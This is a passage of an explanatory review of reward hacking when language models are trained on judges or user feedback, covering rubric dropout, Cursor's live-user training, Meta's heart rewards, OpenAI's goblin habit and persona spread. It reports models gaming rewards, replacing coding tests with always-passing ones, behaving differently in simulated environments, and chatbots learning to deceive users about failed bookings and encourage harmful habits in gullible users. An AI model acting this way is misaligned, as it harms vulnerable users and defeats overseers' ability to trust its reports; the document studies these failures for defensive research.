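The researchers offer a mathematical motivation for dropout but don't present it as an established mechanism. Let f be the share of criteria dropped, wₖ the weight of criterion k, and δₖ a response's verdict on that criterion minus the group's average verdict. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropout multiplies the response's expected lead over the group by 1 − f and adds random variation with variance f(1 − f) Σ wₖ²δₖ². Suppose one letter leads by 4 points because of a single criterion with a weight of 4, and another leads by 4 points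 because of four criteria with a weight of 1, with δ equal to 1 for each of these criteria. With half the criteria dropped, both leads average 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first letter and 1 for the second. Dropout therefore makes the reward noisier for a letter that is good at one thing than for a letter that is good at several.

Yang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3 models of three sizes, using the hard part of HealthBench for medicine and ResearchQA for science. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, was the reference judge. The "late" columns show the average reference score over steps 400 to 600.

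| Model | Peak, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropped | Late, 50% dropped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the 8-billion-parameter model fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Every late score in the table is below the peak that the same model reached without dropout. Stopping training at the peak would therefore work better than using dropout and continuing to train, but finding the peak requires a reference judge or a signal such as the self-internalization gap.

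Most of these figures come from single runs, and in the only setting that was repeated, the gain disappeared. With half the criteria dropped, the 4-billion-parameter medical model scored 26.2 in the first run, which was 3.0 points higher than without dropout. A second run with the same settings scored 23.1. The large gains in science are harder to attribute to chance than the smaller ones in medicine.

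Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens random dropout. If two criteria require the same thing and each is dropped independently with probability one half, both disappear only a quarter of the time. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together, so both disappear half the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six combinations of model and field. But the largest gain again came from the 4-billion-parameter medical model, and in the earlier pair of runs with that model, ordinary dropout was ahead by 1.1 points.

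Dropping 60% of the criteria lowered the largest model's late medical score to 27.7, slightly below its score without dropout. POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the responses differ most, lowered it to 27.0, probably because these are often the criteria the model is learning to game. SERPO may have the same problem because it also favors criteria that separate the current responses, although it keeps rewriting the criteria.

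Scale AI's medical rubrics had about 30 criteria per prompt. SERPO's start with three to eight, and a rubric for one user's letters might be just as short. If at least three criteria always stay in place, few could be dropped from a rubric that short.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Dropout doesn't change the rubric's contents, so it can't add a missing criterion. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to find missing criteria before training begins. One language model writes a response that should satisfy the whole rubric despite a serious defect. If the response earns full marks and a separate quality judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric to catch that defect. The cycle repeats up to seven times and ends early after three rounds without a revision.

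In one example, a response names Paris as the capital of France but says Paris is in Asia. The original rubric checks only the city's name, so the response gets full marks until a revision adds the missing check.

The repaired rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time on average over nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt and 74.0% for the best rival method. They were hardly any longer, with the average number of criteria rising from 4.36 to 4.66 on one group of tests. The researchers then trained three small models on 2,000 prompts and evaluated each on five measures. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. On one measure that corrects for length, the smallest model's win rate rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best rival. For the strongest model, the repaired rubrics beat the best rival by only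 0.3 points on that measure.

This is indirect evidence about reward hacking. The lead remained after corrections for length and formatting, which models commonly exploit to raise their scores, but the experiment doesn't track whether a training score and a reference score diverge over time. The final grader was GPT-4.1, which Liu and colleagues' models had fooled. Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a mistake by the quality judge can also end up in the rubric. For personal preferences, the quality judge would need information about which defects this particular user minds. The user could supply this by reviewing a few of the attacks, which would take far less time than reading thousands of rollouts.

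### Finding the moment when hacking began

A provider can also look for hacking in the records of a training run. Wang, Hao and colleagues built a detection agent from a language model with tools for searching and analyzing saved outputs. The agent is given the prompts, responses, rubrics and overall scores, but is not told which bias the researchers planted. It compares early responses with late ones, proposes a shortcut that might explain the difference, counts how often the shortcut appears, and narrows down the training step at which it spread.

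On the six hacked runs, the estimates from the agent's best version were off by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors, which examined responses one step at a time, missed the hacking in three of the six runs. A single response full of self-praise may just look odd, but comparing it with responses from step 50 shows that the habit is new. The agent needs early outputs to make this comparison, so a provider that wants to use it on a customer's model has to save samples from the beginning of training. Each run contained only one planted bias, whereas real judges have many, and the agent doesn't propose a fix.

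## Training on the reactions of live users

In the experiments with language-model judges, no user saw the outputs that earned the rewards. Some companies instead calculate the reward from what people do with a model's output, such as keeping code or complaining about it. Cursor, an AI code editor now named Grok Build, trains its coding model this way and argues that reward hacking is harder to get away with when the users are real. Cursor pools the reactions of many users to train one shared model, so it isn't optimizing for each user, but its training still shows what kind of reward ordinary use can supply and how much use that takes.

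### Accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor first used the method on Tab, a small model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the principle with a simplified reward. A suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if not, while showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

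0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward is therefore 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance and -0.15 for one with a 10% chance, so in the second case the model gets a higher reward by showing nothing.

Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. After training, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw fewer that they didn't want.

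### A new version every five hours

Composer, Cursor's larger model, is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code across a project. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor trains it on live use:

1. Users work with the current version, and Cursor collects billions of tokens of their interactions.
2. A program turns the users' behavior into rewards and updates the model's weights.
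3. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests to look for significant regressions.
4. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and the cycle starts again.

The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the training data come from the version being trained. Data from older versions would make over-optimization more likely.

The post doesn't give the reward formula. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, says only that Cursor looks for signals that a user was "happy or sad" about an output.

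Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users at the same time (an A/B test). With the newly trained version, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor's post gives no sample sizes, margins of error or starting rates. The training probably rewards something close to the first two measures, so their improvement is better evidence that the training worked as designed than that it rewarded the right things.

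### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and some of its calls are invalid. Cursor originally discarded every training example with an invalid call. The model then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it never received a negative reward for doing so.

Suppose that on one kind of hard task the model makes a real attempt 95% of the time and an invalid call 5% of the time, and that most real attempts fail. The failures get negative rewards, so each update makes real attempts less probable. The invalid calls never reach the training program, so they get no negative reward. Because the two probabilities must add up to 100%, invalid calls become more probable. Jackson and colleagues describe the invalid calls as deliberate, but training could produce them in this way without the model planning anything. Cursor fixed the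 problem by keeping the invalid calls in the data as negative examples.

The other hack was to ask a clarifying question instead of risking a bad edit. Part of Composer's reward came from its edits, and a question contains no edit to penalize. Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad edit −1 and a question 0. If the model has a 40% chance of making a good edit, editing earns −0.2 on average, so asking earns more. Cursor wanted this up to a point, since a programmer who has made an ambiguous request may well prefer a question to a wrong edit.

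With these invented numbers, editing becomes worthwhile again once the chance of success passes 50%. In Cursor's real reward function, the incentive to avoid editing never reversed, because of a quirk that the post doesn't explain, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilize the editing rate. The post doesn't describe how the invalid calls were discovered.

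The tests before each release evidently didn't prevent the decline in editing. Comparing each version only with the one before can miss a slow change. A model that made 1% fewer edits with each version would make 26% fewer after 30 versions, which would take about six days at Cursor's pace.

### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues argue that when a model cheats in simulated training, it just gets a higher score. People trying to get work done are less forgiving, so each attempted hack serves as a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition.

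That is true, but reward hacking happens where the reward fails to capture what users want. Users probably disliked the invalid calls and the needless questions. But Cursor's program had thrown away the evidence about the calls, and any complaints about the questions didn't outweigh the reward gained by avoiding edits. Cursor noticed the decline in editing because it was tracking a quantity other than the reward.

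Monitoring also catches hacks in simulated training. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026), the model began leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments, and at times used no tools except the terminal. Cursor says it adds rewards to correct such behavior when needed. A later model trained on exercises that required rebuilding deleted features. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that this model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another case decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a software interface. Cursor found these shortcuts with AI monitoring tools, without help from users.

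Training on real work also avoids rewarding behavior that appears only in simulations. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Cassano says that the model can sometimes distinguish a simulated environment from a real one and uses tricks in the simulated one to get a better reward.

### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta's experience is stronger evidence against Cursor's argument, because users' reactions improved while the model got worse by other measures. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot to earn "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a response. Because only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one, they trained a judge on a million past responses to predict the probability of a heart, then used its predictions as a reward.

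They combined this judge with two others, one for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and one for safety (weight 0.3), and trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. The versions differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Each then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
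| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users tend to give a heart when they are happy with a conversation and about to leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The judge learned this association, and training on its scores encouraged ending conversations, although the goodbyes were not what had made users happy. When one user typed gibberish, the model with the highest weight said goodbye repeatedly. Both models trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

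Per 100,000 responses, the highest weight brought 28 more hearts and 2,080 more messages containing "bye", or about 74 for each extra heart. Some of the extra hearts were probably deserved, since the model's tone also became warmer and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The helpfulness score comes from another reward model, so it doesn't directly measure harm. But a provider that watched only users' reactions would have chosen the model with the most hacking, which Han and colleagues detected by reading responses and counting words.

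The judge had looked reliable before training began. Across ten earlier models, none of them trained for hearts, its average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from users. But it was poor at telling factual from non-factual responses, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. The researchers tried to filter such cases out of its training data, with little success, and relied on the safety judge to compensate. Safety scores still fell in both models trained for hearts.

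### What one person's data can support

Cursor's argument depends on a reward that captures what users want, large batches of data, and staff who watch aggregate metrics. Of these, large batches are the hardest to replace when all the data come from one person. As with OpenClaw-RL, each live prompt yields only one response, so there are no others to compare it with, and a low reward may only mean that the task was hard or the user was in a bad mood. Cursor averages out this noise over many users.

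Suppose 20% of requests lead to a dissatisfied follow-up, and a new version reduces this by 3.13%, as in Cursor's test, to 19.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, Cursor would need about 63,000 requests for each version. A programmer who made 100 requests a day would take three and a half years to supply them. In a batch of 16, the number that OpenClaw-RL uses for each update, chance alone would typically move the share of dissatisfied follow-ups by ten percentage points, 16 times the improvement. (OpenClaw-RL's written hints make up for some of this.)

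Personal training might achieve much larger gains, which are easier to confirm. If it cut dissatisfied follow-ups from 20% to 10%, about 200 requests for each version would be enough, or four days' work in total. One person's data can therefore reveal a large improvement or a large failure, but rarely a small side effect. Reactions will also become scarcer as agents take on longer jobs. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer usually gets feedback within an hour, but they expect future agents to return to the user only every few hours or less often.

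A reward based on one person's reactions might capture that person's wishes better, because it doesn't average them with anyone else's, but it also depends on that person's habits. Someone who never reads the code will leave both good and bad edits in place, so whether an edit stays is no evidence of its quality. Cursor's pooled data includes complaints from more careful users, which a model trained only on the careless user's reactions would lack.

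Monitoring can still catch large changes. If a personal model's editing rate fell from 70% to 40%, about 40 responses from each version would usually be enough to detect the drop. But the rate may have fallen because the customer moved from writing code to planning. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, a provider with 10,000 personal models would also get about 100 false alarms from each round of checks. Averages across customers would help find a fault in a shared reward function, since the fault would push many of the models in the same direction, but they would not reveal a hack that depends on one customer's habits.

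### Rewards based on a user's history

Written reactions are far more common than hearts. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify users' messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. It found that 26.5% of the messages repeated an earlier request with added feedback or clarification. At that rate, someone who sends 30 messages a day would give about eight such reactions a day, compared with one heart a month at the rate Meta observed.

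The researchers, most of them at Meta, call their approach reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). A language model first summarizes a user's past conversations as a "persona", a short text describing that person's preferences. RLHI can then use this in two ways. If the user has objected to a response, the model rewrites it in light of the objection, and training favors the rewrite over the original. If there is no objection, the model writes 64 responses, and a reward model that has the persona in its input picks the best and the worst. In both cases, training increases

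log σ(β[log r(y⁺) − log r(y⁻)])

where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the other one. The ratio r(y) is the response's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the starting model, β sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting point, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Both probabilities depend on the persona, so one shared model can learn to answer different people differently.

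Jin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on fixed records, without live users. OpenAI's o3 then compared the model's responses with ChatGPT's original ones for 100 users, using each user's earlier conversations to judge which response suited them better. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won.

| Training | Personalization | Following instructions | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
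| None | 38.2 | 30.6 | 32.5 |
| Reward without persona | 52.7 | 43.3 | 47.9 |
| Reward with persona | 61.0 | 46.8 | 51.3 |
| Rewrites after user feedback | 54.6 | 45.5 | 52.0 |

The personal reward raised the personalization score by 22.8 points and the reward without a persona raised it by 14.5, so nearly two thirds of the larger gain required no information about the user. Ten recruited participants preferred the two RLHI models to the starting model in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons. But they were judging on behalf of other people, so the study doesn't establish that the original users would have agreed.

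Training on rewrites improved the user-based score by 23.4 points when an automated judge first filtered the user feedback, but by only 2.5 points without the filter. Some of the feedback was harmful, contradicted the user's earlier requests or came with a poor prompt. A provider may therefore need a judge to select which reactions to train on, and the judge's biases can then affect the result.

Data from 1,268 users also produced a better model than the same amount of data from ten users. This favors pooling users' data, but it doesn't show that a private model would work badly for its owner, because the evaluation used conversations held out from training and didn't test how well each model served those ten people.

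### From one user to an organization

Jackson and colleagues write that Cursor is exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organizations or types of work. Training on an organization's data would avoid some of the difficulties of training on one person's. An organization with 500 programmers, each making 100 requests a day, would supply the 126,000 requests in the earlier example in two and a half days, and its careful users would partly make up for its careless ones.

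No such model seems to have followed. *Introducing Composer 2.5* doesn't mention one, and Cursor has since moved toward broader shared models. Cursor's *Grok 4.5 is now available!* describes a model trained with SpaceXAI on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, using a training mix deliberately broader than Composer's. For the later Grok 4.7, Cursor used a larger base model and gave more weight to problems that take many hours. The editor changed its name in November 2026 but kept its agent software, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026).

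Grok 4.5 also shows how a regression test can lose its value. Before each release, Cursor runs several test suites, including CursorBench, which uses tasks from Cursor engineers' own work. *Model Drop*, a newsletter article on Grok 4.5, reports that Cursor left CursorBench out of the launch materials because a copy of Cursor's codebase had accidentally entered the training data. The same problem would arise for a model tailored to one organization if its tests came from the code it was trained on.

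## A reward for one ChatGPT personality that changed the whole model

A company that doesn't want to train a model for each customer can offer a few ready-made styles that all run on the same weights. OpenAI's ChatGPT, for example, lets users pick a personality, then places a matching system prompt (standing instructions for the model) before the conversation. One option was "Nerdy", whose prompt included the instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI also trained the model with a reward for this style, which applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the reward gave high scores to metaphors about goblins and other creatures, and that the habit spread to conversations with users who had never chosen Nerdy.

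OpenAI designed the reward for a style that many people shared, so this was not per-user optimization. The company doesn't say what kind of judge produced the scores. But the creatures were a clear case of personalization drift, and they also appeared in responses to users who had not asked for any customization.

### How OpenAI found the cause

In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in tone. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%.

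The first investigation stopped at these counts. OpenAI writes that the numbers did not look especially alarming at the time, and no test score had fallen in a way that pointed to a particular change in training. Nobody could tell from a total for all of ChatGPT which users were getting the goblins, let alone which reward was responsible. OpenAI doesn't mention a breakdown by personality at this stage.

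Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, in March 2026. Some users complained of seeing the word "goblin" in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. This time OpenAI looked at traffic by personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses therefore had about 78 times as many mentions as other responses ((66.7/2.5) ÷ (33.3/97.5)), whereas an internet fashion for goblins would have spread more evenly across personalities.

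The Nerdy prompt asks for playful language, so the prompt alone might have explained the difference. To check the training, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare rollouts that mentioned a goblin or gremlin with rollouts for the same task that didn't. The task had to be the same because a question about fantasy games will naturally produce goblins. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

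OpenAI doesn't say how much higher the outputs with creature words scored. The comparison also doesn't show whether the word itself raised the score, since an output that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too. Deleting the creature from an output and scoring it again would have settled this, but OpenAI reports no such test. The training has the same effect either way, because a high score reinforces the whole output.

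The last steps concerned the spread. OpenAI tracked mentions over the course of training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both. It then searched the training data for the next model, GPT-5.5, and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". A wider search added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the list. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

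The audit explains the habit's growth better than its origin. Gizmodo reports that some users had noticed creatures in ChatGPT's responses for at least a year. Training can only reinforce what a model already produces, so the Nerdy reward probably amplified an existing habit. OpenAI doesn't explain why the reward favored creatures.

### Two routes out of the Nerdy setting

One way the reward could affect other personalities is through the weights they all share. When a user changes personality, only the prompt changes, and the same weights still calculate the probability of the next word. Suppose training raises the model's internal score for "goblin" by a fixed amount c whatever the prompt. This multiplies the odds of the word by e^c in every setting, so if c is 2.3, the odds rise tenfold. A Nerdy response that had a 1 in 100 chance of a goblin would now have a chance of about 1 in 11, and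 another response would go from 1 in 7,800 to 1 in 780. A fixed shift of this kind would produce the near-equal proportional rise that OpenAI observed. Most of what the model learned apparently did not depend on the prompt that had triggered the reward, although people outside the Nerdy setting would still have seen few goblins.

The released models fit this picture less well. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives the change in goblin mentions between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 for each personality:

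| Personality | Change in mentions |
| --- | --- |
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | Fell |

Mentions of goblins rose less steeply in the default personality than in Nerdy, so the shift didn't carry over in full. The largest rises were in the informal styles, and the prompts for the businesslike ones may have suppressed the habit. OpenAI's post doesn't reconcile these figures with the ones from training. The training tasks may have led to more metaphors than everyday requests do, or later training may have undone part of the change. Still, the default personality's 64% rise means that about four in ten of the goblins in its responses were new.

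The habit can also spread through training data. Developers often reuse a model's outputs for supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce example responses. Suppose 10% of outputs mention a goblin, and their higher scores make them 1.5 times as likely as the rest to become examples. They will then make up 14% of the examples. If each new model copies the rate in its examples and the selection repeats, the share grows to 20% and then 27%. A model trained on these examples can pick up the habit without the Nerdy prompt or the Nerdy reward.

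OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 dropped, as one would expect if two thirds of them came from that setting. But retiring the personality removed a prompt and didn't change the weights or the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so its data already contained the creatures. It never offered Nerdy, yet it mentioned them more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI doesn't say how much each route contributed.

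OpenAI removed the reward from later training and filtered out training data containing creature words. It also added an instruction to the prompt for GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The instruction appeared twice.

### Why some habits spread and others stay put

Rewarding a model under one prompt doesn't always change its behavior under others. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to predict when it will. They propose that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant that answers when no system prompt specifies another, and that this persona also influences behavior under every other prompt. On this account, a new behavior spreads when the training prompt evokes a persona close to the default, because training then changes what all the prompts share. Training under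 a more distant prompt mostly changes behavior under that prompt.

To test this, they trained two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on four habits: mentioning goblins, confirming users' wrong answers, cheating on coding tests and keeping reasoning short. For each habit they trained a separate adapter under each of 15 system prompts, which makes 120 adapters. They measured how narrowly a habit stayed in place by

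Δ = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

When the 8-billion-parameter model learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned them in 60.1% of responses under that prompt and 50.5% under others. The difference, Δ, was only 9.6 points, so the habit had spread almost fully to other prompts.

The researchers also measured each prompt's distance from the default before any training. They ran 10,000 web texts through the model, averaged its internal activations, and compared the result with the average without a system prompt. Habits tended to be narrower when the distance was greater, with an average correlation of 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.59 for the larger. The higher correlation accounts for about half of the variation, so Zhao and colleagues recommend using the distance to rank prompts, not to forecast how far a given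 habit will spread.

One of the 15 prompts was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. When the researchers taught the goblin habit under this prompt alone, it hardly spread, with a Δ of 61.9 points. The habit spread broadly from prompts of this kind only after the researchers had first taught it without a system prompt. The table gives averages over three special prompts.

| Goblin training | Mentions under the special prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
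| --- | --- | --- |
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Special prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then special prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training under a special prompt alone left goblin mentions elsewhere at 0.4%, but adding it after the earlier training raised them by 21.6 points, from 46.4% to 68.0%. The researchers also tried an earlier stage without goblins that taught the model to respond to web texts under the Nerdy sentence as it would without a system prompt. This reduced Δ only to 51.3 for the goblin habit, but from 18.5 to about zero for cheating on coding tests.

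In these experiments, the goblin habit spread widely only if the default persona had already learned it. At OpenAI, reusing outputs as general training data could have taught the default persona the habit, in which case the two routes strengthened each other. This is a conjecture, since Zhao and colleagues taught the habit to much smaller models by example, without a reward. *Story Imprinting* (2026) gives some separate support to the idea that closeness matters. It found that models trained on stories picked up traits mainly from characters who resembled the helpful assistant. With a sarcastic system prompt, sarcastic characters had more influence.

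### Keeping the habit where it belongs

Instructions only partly correct a habit in the default persona. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to accept harmful requests, using no system prompt, and then added a prompt telling it to refuse them. It still accepted 26.2%, while the original model accepted none.

Their alternative acts during training. It adds a KL penalty that applies only when the system prompt is absent:

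L = L(task) + KL(starting model ‖ new model, both without a system prompt)

The penalty applies to any change in the model's default behavior but not to changes under the training prompt. With it, goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 50.5% to 6.1% in the larger model and from 39.4% to 4.5% in the smaller one. Mentions under the training prompt rose slightly.

The researchers also tried a version of the penalty in reinforcement learning, on coding problems where the model could replace the official test with one that always passed. With standard GRPO, the model cheated this way in 42% to 55% of responses, depending on the prompt, and even a prompt forbidding it didn't help. The new penalty reduced the rate to at most 0.2%. An ordinary KL penalty of the same strength also eliminated the cheat, but improved accuracy less. Under the training prompt, accuracy rose from 38.0% before training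 to 40.7% with the ordinary penalty and 44.2% with the new one. That 3.5-point gap is only about five of the 150 test problems, and is within the variation between runs.

A provider could use this method by giving each customer a distinctive system prompt and penalizing changes in the model's behavior when that prompt is absent. The method would not help if the customer's model were trained under the standard prompt, because the penalty would then work against the customization.

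### When there is no word to count

Separate adapters would have blocked the first route between users, though within one customer's model, a habit rewarded in client letters could still turn up in medical answers. They would not block the second route. If a provider trains its next base model on outputs from customized models, habits that a judge rewarded for one customer can spread to every customer.

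OpenAI could filter its data because it knew which words to look for, although its first search covered two words and missed the raccoons. *The goblins are the paperclips*, a May 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people noticed this case only because the habit involved a single noun. It lists changes that a text search would miss, such as in how often a model uses its tools, how it formats answers or how well its confidence matches its accuracy. A slow increase in flattery would be harder to count than mentions of goblins and more harmful. The essay also guesses that such leaks are much more common than the visible cases, but it offers no data.

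Filtering may fail even when the provider knows exactly what to remove. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes "subliminal learning", in which a model picks up another model's trait from outputs that never mention it. For example, a model told to be obsessed with cats writes sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers starts to favor cats.

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), Vo, Nguyen and colleagues repeated this step ten times. They taught three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model to prefer owls, had each write number sequences, and discarded every output that contained a letter. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on each set of remaining outputs, then repeated the process with the new models, producing three chains. When asked to choose an animal, the first models named owls in every answer. The rate fell to 55.6% after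 one step and 21.1% after ten, while the original model never named owls. The researchers chose two of the three chains because their outputs passed the filter at a high rate, so other chains might lose the trait faster.

Testing can also miss such a trait. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard system prompt, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, so an audit run only without that prompt would have passed them. But their internal activations were still shifted in the owl direction on every question.

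This evidence applies more directly to adapters than to OpenAI's case. Every model in the chains was an adapter on the same base model, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect depends on adapter training. A provider would come close to the experiment's conditions if it pooled outputs from many customers' adapters to train new adapters on the same base.

A judge can also pass on a trait through its scores alone. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, write lists of numbers or invented syllables. A judge with a hidden preference for one animal scored each list by the probability it assigned to that list. The model in training saw only its own lists and the scores, but GRPO still moved its preference toward the judge's animal in 17 of 48 experimental settings. The effects were small, typically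 changing the relative probability of two animals' names by about 7%.

The judge in these settings was the student's own base model with the preference added, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges of a different model family. OpenClaw-RL's personal agents and SERPO both used a judge built from the same model they were training. If a provider gave such a judge extra instructions about a customer's tastes, the setup would be close to the one in which Kim and Choi found transfer.

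## Training for a user's approval

The reward behind ChatGPT's goblins favored a style. Rewarding a model for the user's approval is riskier, because people sometimes approve of answers that are false or bad for them. A model trained this way may become sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering its user when it should disagree. Training can build in this tendency, but a description of the user in the prompt can also bring it out without changing the weights.

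### Simulated users who reward bad advice

The classic demonstration is *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot with 8 billion parameters and prior safety training, on the ratings of simulated users. A language model played each user and was in effect the judge. It rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each.

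After each round, the program acted as if the user had clicked thumbs up on the top sixteenth of conversations and thumbs down on the bottom sixteenth. It then updated the weights with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), a method that learns from separate good and bad examples instead of paired comparisons.

| Setting | What users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | To encourage the habit |
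| Booking tickets | Hearing nothing about a failed booking | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | Enjoying the risky choice | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds, although the starting model had rarely given any. In one example, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it. The chatbot called this plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behavior.

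Few real people would reward advice like this, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Most users now rewarded sound advice, but a gullible minority rewarded harmful encouragement. Each conversation began with notes, presented as the chatbot's memory, that hinted at whether the user was gullible or independent. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

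The researchers also gave a model trained with 10% gullible users two versions of the notes about a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days. When the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the model urged him to take a small dose to get through the week. When they described him as open to other ways of managing stress, the model encouraged him to stay clean.

The chatbot also learned to target gullible users when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In another test, half the users were gullible, and the only other difference between them and the rest was that they preferred red to blue. The chatbot learned to target them even faster. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first. When the opening messages gave no clue, the chatbot had to work out who was gullible from the conversation, and it behaved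 harmfully in 75% of conversations with gullible users and 20% of those with others.

### Why average scores look normal

Suppose most users rate honest advice 8 and harmful encouragement 2, while the gullible 2% rate honest advice 4 and encouragement 9. These are the average ratings for three ways of behaving:

| Behavior | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| Honest with everyone | 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 4 = 7.92 |
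| Encouraging everyone | 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 9 = 2.14 |
| Encouraging only the gullible | 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 9 = 8.02 |

Targeting yields the highest reward, but it raises the average by only 0.10, which a provider could easily mistake for a small improvement in service. Someone who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of finding no harmful ones.

A change that barely moves the average can still strongly influence training. The published algorithm ranks a round's conversations together and trains on the top 6.25%. If the gullible users gave the highest ratings, their 2% of conversations could make up almost a third of the selected examples.

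Standard safety tests also missed the change. Williams and colleagues ran one test for toxic language and two for sycophancy, which checked whether the model gave in to wrong answers on quiz questions or praised work that the user liked. After training with 2% gullible users, the model scored the same as before. The tests included no users like the ones the model had learned to target, so they never triggered the behavior.

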